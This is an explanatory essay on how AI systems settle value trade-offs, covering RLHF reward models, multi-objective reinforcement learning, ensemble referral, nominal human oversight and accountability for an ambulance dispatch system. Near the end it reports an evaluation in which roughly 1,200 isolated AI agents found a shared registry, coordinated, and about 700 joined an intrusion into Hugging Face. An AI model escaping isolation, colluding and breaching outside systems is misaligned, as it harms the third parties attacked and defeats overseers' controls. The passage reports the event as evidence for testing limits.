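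Dobbe and colleagues argue that those who develop and govern such systems have a duty to mediate these conflicts, and that people should be able to register dissent during design, training and deployment. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how to respond to the dissent.

### How systems settle trade-offs now

At every time step, the planner in a self-driving car chooses among candidate paths. In the standard practice Wang describes, it scores each path on safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, adds the weighted scores, and picks the path with the lowest total penalty. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. The weights affect how risk is distributed, though nobody claims that they reflect a defensible judgement about how to distribute it. For example, a higher weight on progress may mean that the car passes cyclists with less room. The car applies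 fixed weights, as in the table's second row, but no public body chose them.

Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses and say which is better, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* that fits their answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is:

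1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A response that is more helpful but also riskier gets a single score, so the reward model contains an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety that nobody had to state.

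### Keeping the rewards separate

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise one reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives it a separate reward for each objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) explains two ways to use these rewards. If the designers know how to combine them, the agent can learn the policy that is best under that formula. If they don't, it can learn a set of policies, each best under a different formula, and people can choose among them later. With the second approach, the ambulance software could return four dispatch policies with results like those of A, B, C and D, and the council could pick one.

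They argue for separate rewards partly because a weighted sum can miss an option like plan C, so a single reward may not capture what people want. Separate rewards also let the software switch to another policy without retraining if the council changes its rate, for example from 1.9 points per life to 0.7. If each reward represents one group's interests, the formula can give the most weight to whichever group is doing worst.

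Most of these methods are efficient only with two to four objectives, but representing one well-known theory of basic human values would require ten. Consulting people about the choice of policy also takes time and runs into the usual problems with voting.

A less obvious drawback, described by Vamplew and Foale (2026) in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, is that an agent with a non-linear formula for combining its objectives generally needs to keep measuring its rewards after training, which can be expensive for a robot in the real world. In their example, an agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance and then chooses which of the two to add. It aims to maximize the smaller of its two totals. If it knows what it received first, it can always finish with (4, 4), which scores 4. If it doesn't, it chooses correctly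 half the time and scores 2 on average, so it would do better to take a certain (3, 3) if one were available. Ambulance software that balances town against countryside would likewise need a running record of how well it had served each, which the council should want anyway.

A more basic reply is that an agent with several objectives still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes this point and models how training might settle that choice. Suppose the environment rewards completing a task 80% of the time and following a rule of conduct the other 20%, and copies of an agent die out when they take the unrewarded action. If every copy always does the task, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies do the task and 20% follow the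 rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

In the same model, an agent with fixed linear weights favours the task more and more as the stakes rise, even where people never reward it. An agent that learns from experience comes to match the trade-offs people reward, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. The evidence comes from a theoretical model and experiments with small neural networks, so it doesn't establish that deployed language models behave the same way. If they do, whoever controls the training environment determines how they make trade-offs, though anyone who controls later training can change this.

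The reply is correct, but it doesn't refute the case for separate rewards. An agent must make some trade-off when it acts, and a set of policies lets the council choose which one.

### Agents that never find a choice hard

Wang argues that agents designed to optimise can't identify the cases in which people's preferences are incomplete:

1. An agent that maximises a single score gives every option a number. For any two options, one is therefore better or they are equal, and no pair can remain unranked.
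2. An agent that computes the Pareto frontier can list both B and D. But it would do so whether people thought the plans equal, found them incomparable, or clearly preferred one.
3. No later step in the optimisation supplies the missing distinction.

Wang sees three harms in this. If no precise set of weights is correct, giving an agent precise weights misrepresents people's values, even when every expert agrees about those values. People may reasonably distrust a decision-maker that never treats a choice as hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had left his mother without hesitating. Finally, choices are unreliable training data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after long deliberation, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

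Wang argues that an even spread of an agent's probabilities over the options does not show that they are incomparable, because it may just as well mean that they are equal or that the agent lacks information. On Wang's view, a language model that describes a choice as hard is playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of its own. Developers could in principle train a model to predict which options people find incomparable, but Wang doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can reliably distinguish incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones.

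This doubt matters less for the county than for philosophy. If a program flagged B and D as a close call without knowing why, the council would still know to examine those two options more closely.

An agent that identified a hard choice would still have to resolve it. People sometimes do this by reconsidering their aims until they prefer one option. Wang holds that no known technology lets an agent do the same, since even programs that modify their own rewards do so within limits that people designed. Building an agent that could do this may also be unwise, because its goals could drift away from ours and become harder to trace, and because people should perhaps keep some trade-offs for themselves. In the county, such an agent would have the power described in the table's last row, and the council would have to answer for a rate that might have changed since its last meeting.

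An agent that can't resolve a hard choice could pick at random or refer the choice to a person. A random pick is fast and takes few resources, but it is often inappropriate for serious choices. Wang accepts that referral is often right but objects to making it a universal rule. Driving may involve many hard choices, and a car that referred each one to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses.

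### A jury of models

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz, who liken a person who has several permissible rankings to a jury whose members disagree. The agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the agent takes it; otherwise, the choice is hard.

Suppose the county's agent contains three models, which value a life at 0.5, 2 and 5 points of coverage:

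| Plan | 0.5 points per life | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 220 | 520 |
| B | 95 | 230 | 500 |
| C | 95 | 200 | 410 |
| D | 110 | 170 | 290 |
| E | 85 | 175 | 355 |

The three models each pick a different option (D, B and A), so the agent refers the case to the council. All three rank C above E, so the agent can reject E without asking the council. Saving one more life under B doesn't change any model's choice, which is what the small-improvement test requires. B would have to save more than 120 lives for all three models to pick it.

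With two objectives and a weighted sum, the middle model isn't needed to decide whether to refer the case. One plan's lead over another changes in a straight line as the rate rises, so a plan that wins at both 0.5 and 5 also wins at every rate in between. Whoever sets the ends of the range therefore decides which trade-offs people see. If the three models used rates of 1, 2 and 2.9 points per life, B would win in all of them, and the council would never hear about the case.

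The agent should also send the council the whole frontier, because the models' favourites alone would leave out C.

Wang presents the idea as a concept and hasn't tested it. It would probably be slower and more expensive than using one model. Wang distinguishes it from methods for handling uncertainty about the weights because it doesn't assume that one set is correct. But a program that used the same three models to represent uncertainty would refer the same cases to the council. The two would differ only in why their designers chose the weights, so a referral can't show the council whether the options are incomparable or one is better and the agent doesn't know which.

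### What happens when principles conflict

A developer might avoid numerical weights by giving a model written principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", but these also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method in which training draws on one principle at a time, chosen at random. This leaves open which principle should take priority when two conflict.

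Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to settle such conflicts "alignment discretion". They measured it in two public collections of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, using 21 principles from an earlier project. For each pair of responses, the language model GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or had no bearing on the choice.

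Where the principles agreed, an annotator had no conflict to settle. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the annotator chose the other response anyway:

| Annotator | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 14.4 |
| Reward models | 21.0–22.9 | 13.1–18.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after training on a reward model | 66.1, 67.3 | 48.2, 50.3 |
| Mistral-7B, before and after the same training | 8.0, 9.1 | 58.7, 60.1 |
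| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That description is harsh on the people, since neither collection came with this list of principles and GPT-4o may have misread some cases. GPT-4o's own low figures are weak evidence because it was also the judge. The language models are now small or old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

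Training hardly changed the two small models, although the reward models' figures were fairly close to people's. Buyl and colleagues conclude that such training may not be enough to pass people's discretion on to a language model. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes more broadly that the principles applied in practice can differ considerably from the written ones.

The study also offers a way to find out which principles are in force. It counts how often each principle wins when it conflicts with another, then rates the principles the way chess players are rated. A developer could publish the ratings, and an accountable body could decide whether to accept them.

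### What the scores leave out

A person choosing among policies may see only their scores, which can be misleading. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) show this in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a simulated submarine that looks for valuable treasure and tries to reach it quickly. They placed treasure on both sides of the map, so two policies with nearly the same scores might send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were hostile territory, the person couldn't tell from the scores which policies entered it.

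The researchers used a neural network to summarise 50 runs of each policy, then checked whether policies with similar scores also behaved similarly. They measured this on a scale where 1 means that neighbours in score are also neighbours in behaviour. The result was about 0.5 for this map, which they had designed to show the problem. In two robot simulations, it was 0.99 for a running robot with 80 policies and about 0.95 for a hopping robot with 160.

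So scores were usually a good guide to behaviour, with some exceptions. One hopping policy lunged forward with large movements, while its neighbour on the frontier stayed upright and moved smoothly. Similarly, two dispatch policies might each save 90 lives and reach 50% of rural residents but leave different valleys waiting. The method can flag such pairs, but Mone and colleagues stress that people have to judge whether the difference matters.

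In driving, one more path can mean less risk for one person and more for another. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, simulate a car at a junction with an ambulance close behind it, parked vehicles on both sides and a pedestrian stepping out in front. If the planner treats every rule as absolute, no path is allowed and the car freezes. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Their planner instead works in three steps:

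1. It relaxes the negotiable rules by the smallest total amount that makes some path possible.
2. It allows a little more relaxation and uses the ε-constraint method to look for paths with non-dominated combinations of risk to the other road users.
3. It takes the path closest to what a standard controller would have done.

Wu and Lyu say that moving along this frontier shows how reducing the risk to a vehicle increases the risk to a pedestrian. Exposing that transfer of risk is valuable, but they tested only two simulated scenes and give no risk figures, so its size is unknown. The final step is another automatic rule, and staying close to a standard controller is no reason to put the risk on the pedestrian instead of the ambulance.

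The settings contain value judgements too. The only non-negotiable rule in either scene is to stay within the drivable area, so keeping a safe distance from the pedestrian is negotiable. Risk is the probability of a collision times its severity times the victim's vulnerability, and severity depends on the masses involved. With the study's masses, hitting the ambulance is about 17 times as severe as hitting the pedestrian at the same relative speed, assuming a common scale for severity, as the formula suggests. The pedestrian counts as three times as vulnerable, so if the collisions are equally likely, the ambulance's risk is still nearly six times as high. This difference doesn't affect which paths are dominated, because each road user's risk is a separate objective. But a regulator who compared the two numbers directly would badly underrate the danger to the pedestrian.

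### When sign-off is nominal

A common safeguard is to have a person approve or reject a system's recommendations, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In one trial, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies report frequent overrides.

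A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is working. The same paper describes evidence that some departures from an algorithm's advice may reflect racial bias, and other evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm. Counting overrides can't distinguish biased overrides from those that improve on the algorithm's advice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. It cites flight crews who followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and dermatologists whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky, however, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier practice. Ordinary office workloads leave little time for reflection. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default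 Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about four minutes on each request for judgment against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists known remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, see a range instead of a single figure, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree. Managers can limit reviewers' workload and audit a sample of approvals. For a trade-off, the reviewer should also see the best alternative and the rate at which it would win, because an official who approves B without knowing that A wins above three points per life has checked very little.

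Even good reviewers can't help with cases they never receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment didn't test how well reviewers performed. In Wang's ensemble, the range of weights determines which outputs reach them.

Nominal oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The official who clicks a button to approve every ambulance move is in this position. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. He proposed instead requiring agencies to show, before adopting an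 algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Among other things, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

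These powers are useful, but they concern particular outputs. An official could reverse a hundred ambulance moves without changing the rate that produced them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking whether reviewers' disagreements with a system feed into later updates. That question comes closer to the problem, but the county would also need to know who decides on those updates.

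### Decisions too fast for review

Wu and Lyu's simulated car plans two seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. Decisions about moving an ambulance allow more time, but still too little for a council to meet. People therefore have to do most of their deciding before the agent acts and most of their checking afterwards.

The council should publish the weights in terms that residents can dispute, such as 1.9 points of rural coverage per life, and the range of outcomes where those weights apply. If it chooses from a set of policies instead of using weights, it should publish what would be gained and lost under each policy, and why it chose the one it did.

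Weights alone won't protect a minimum level of service, so if the council wants the valley always to have an ambulance within reach, it has to set that as a limit. Brennan and colleagues note that a hard prohibition can prevent a disastrous violation but does harm if it is mistaken. The limit should therefore be narrow, and the council should be able to lift it.

The limit on the software's scope also has to hold in practice. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate tasks in isolated computing environments. The agents found a shared registry and used it to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ambulance software is much simpler, but it too should have no access to systems it doesn't need, and someone should test whether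 it can get around its limits.

For each move, the software should record the options, their predicted results, the weights in force and what happened. Auditors can then look for patterns that don't show in the scores, such as one valley repeatedly losing its ambulance. Keeping these records can also help meet part of Wang's objection to referral. When an ensemble disagrees and there is no time to ask, the software can use the council's published rate and mark the case for later review. If hundreds of marked cases involve the same road, the council will know to discuss that road.

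An appeal can correct wrong data, compensate someone for a breach of the rules, or force the council to reconsider a limit or a rate, though it can't bring back an ambulance that went elsewhere. The people who hear appeals therefore need access to the records and a way to send complaints about the trade-off itself to whoever can change it.

That has to be a named body. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The county should also record who may change the weights, how quickly they can do so, and who can suspend the software in the meantime. If only the supplier can change the rate, the county has given the supplier control of the weights, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.
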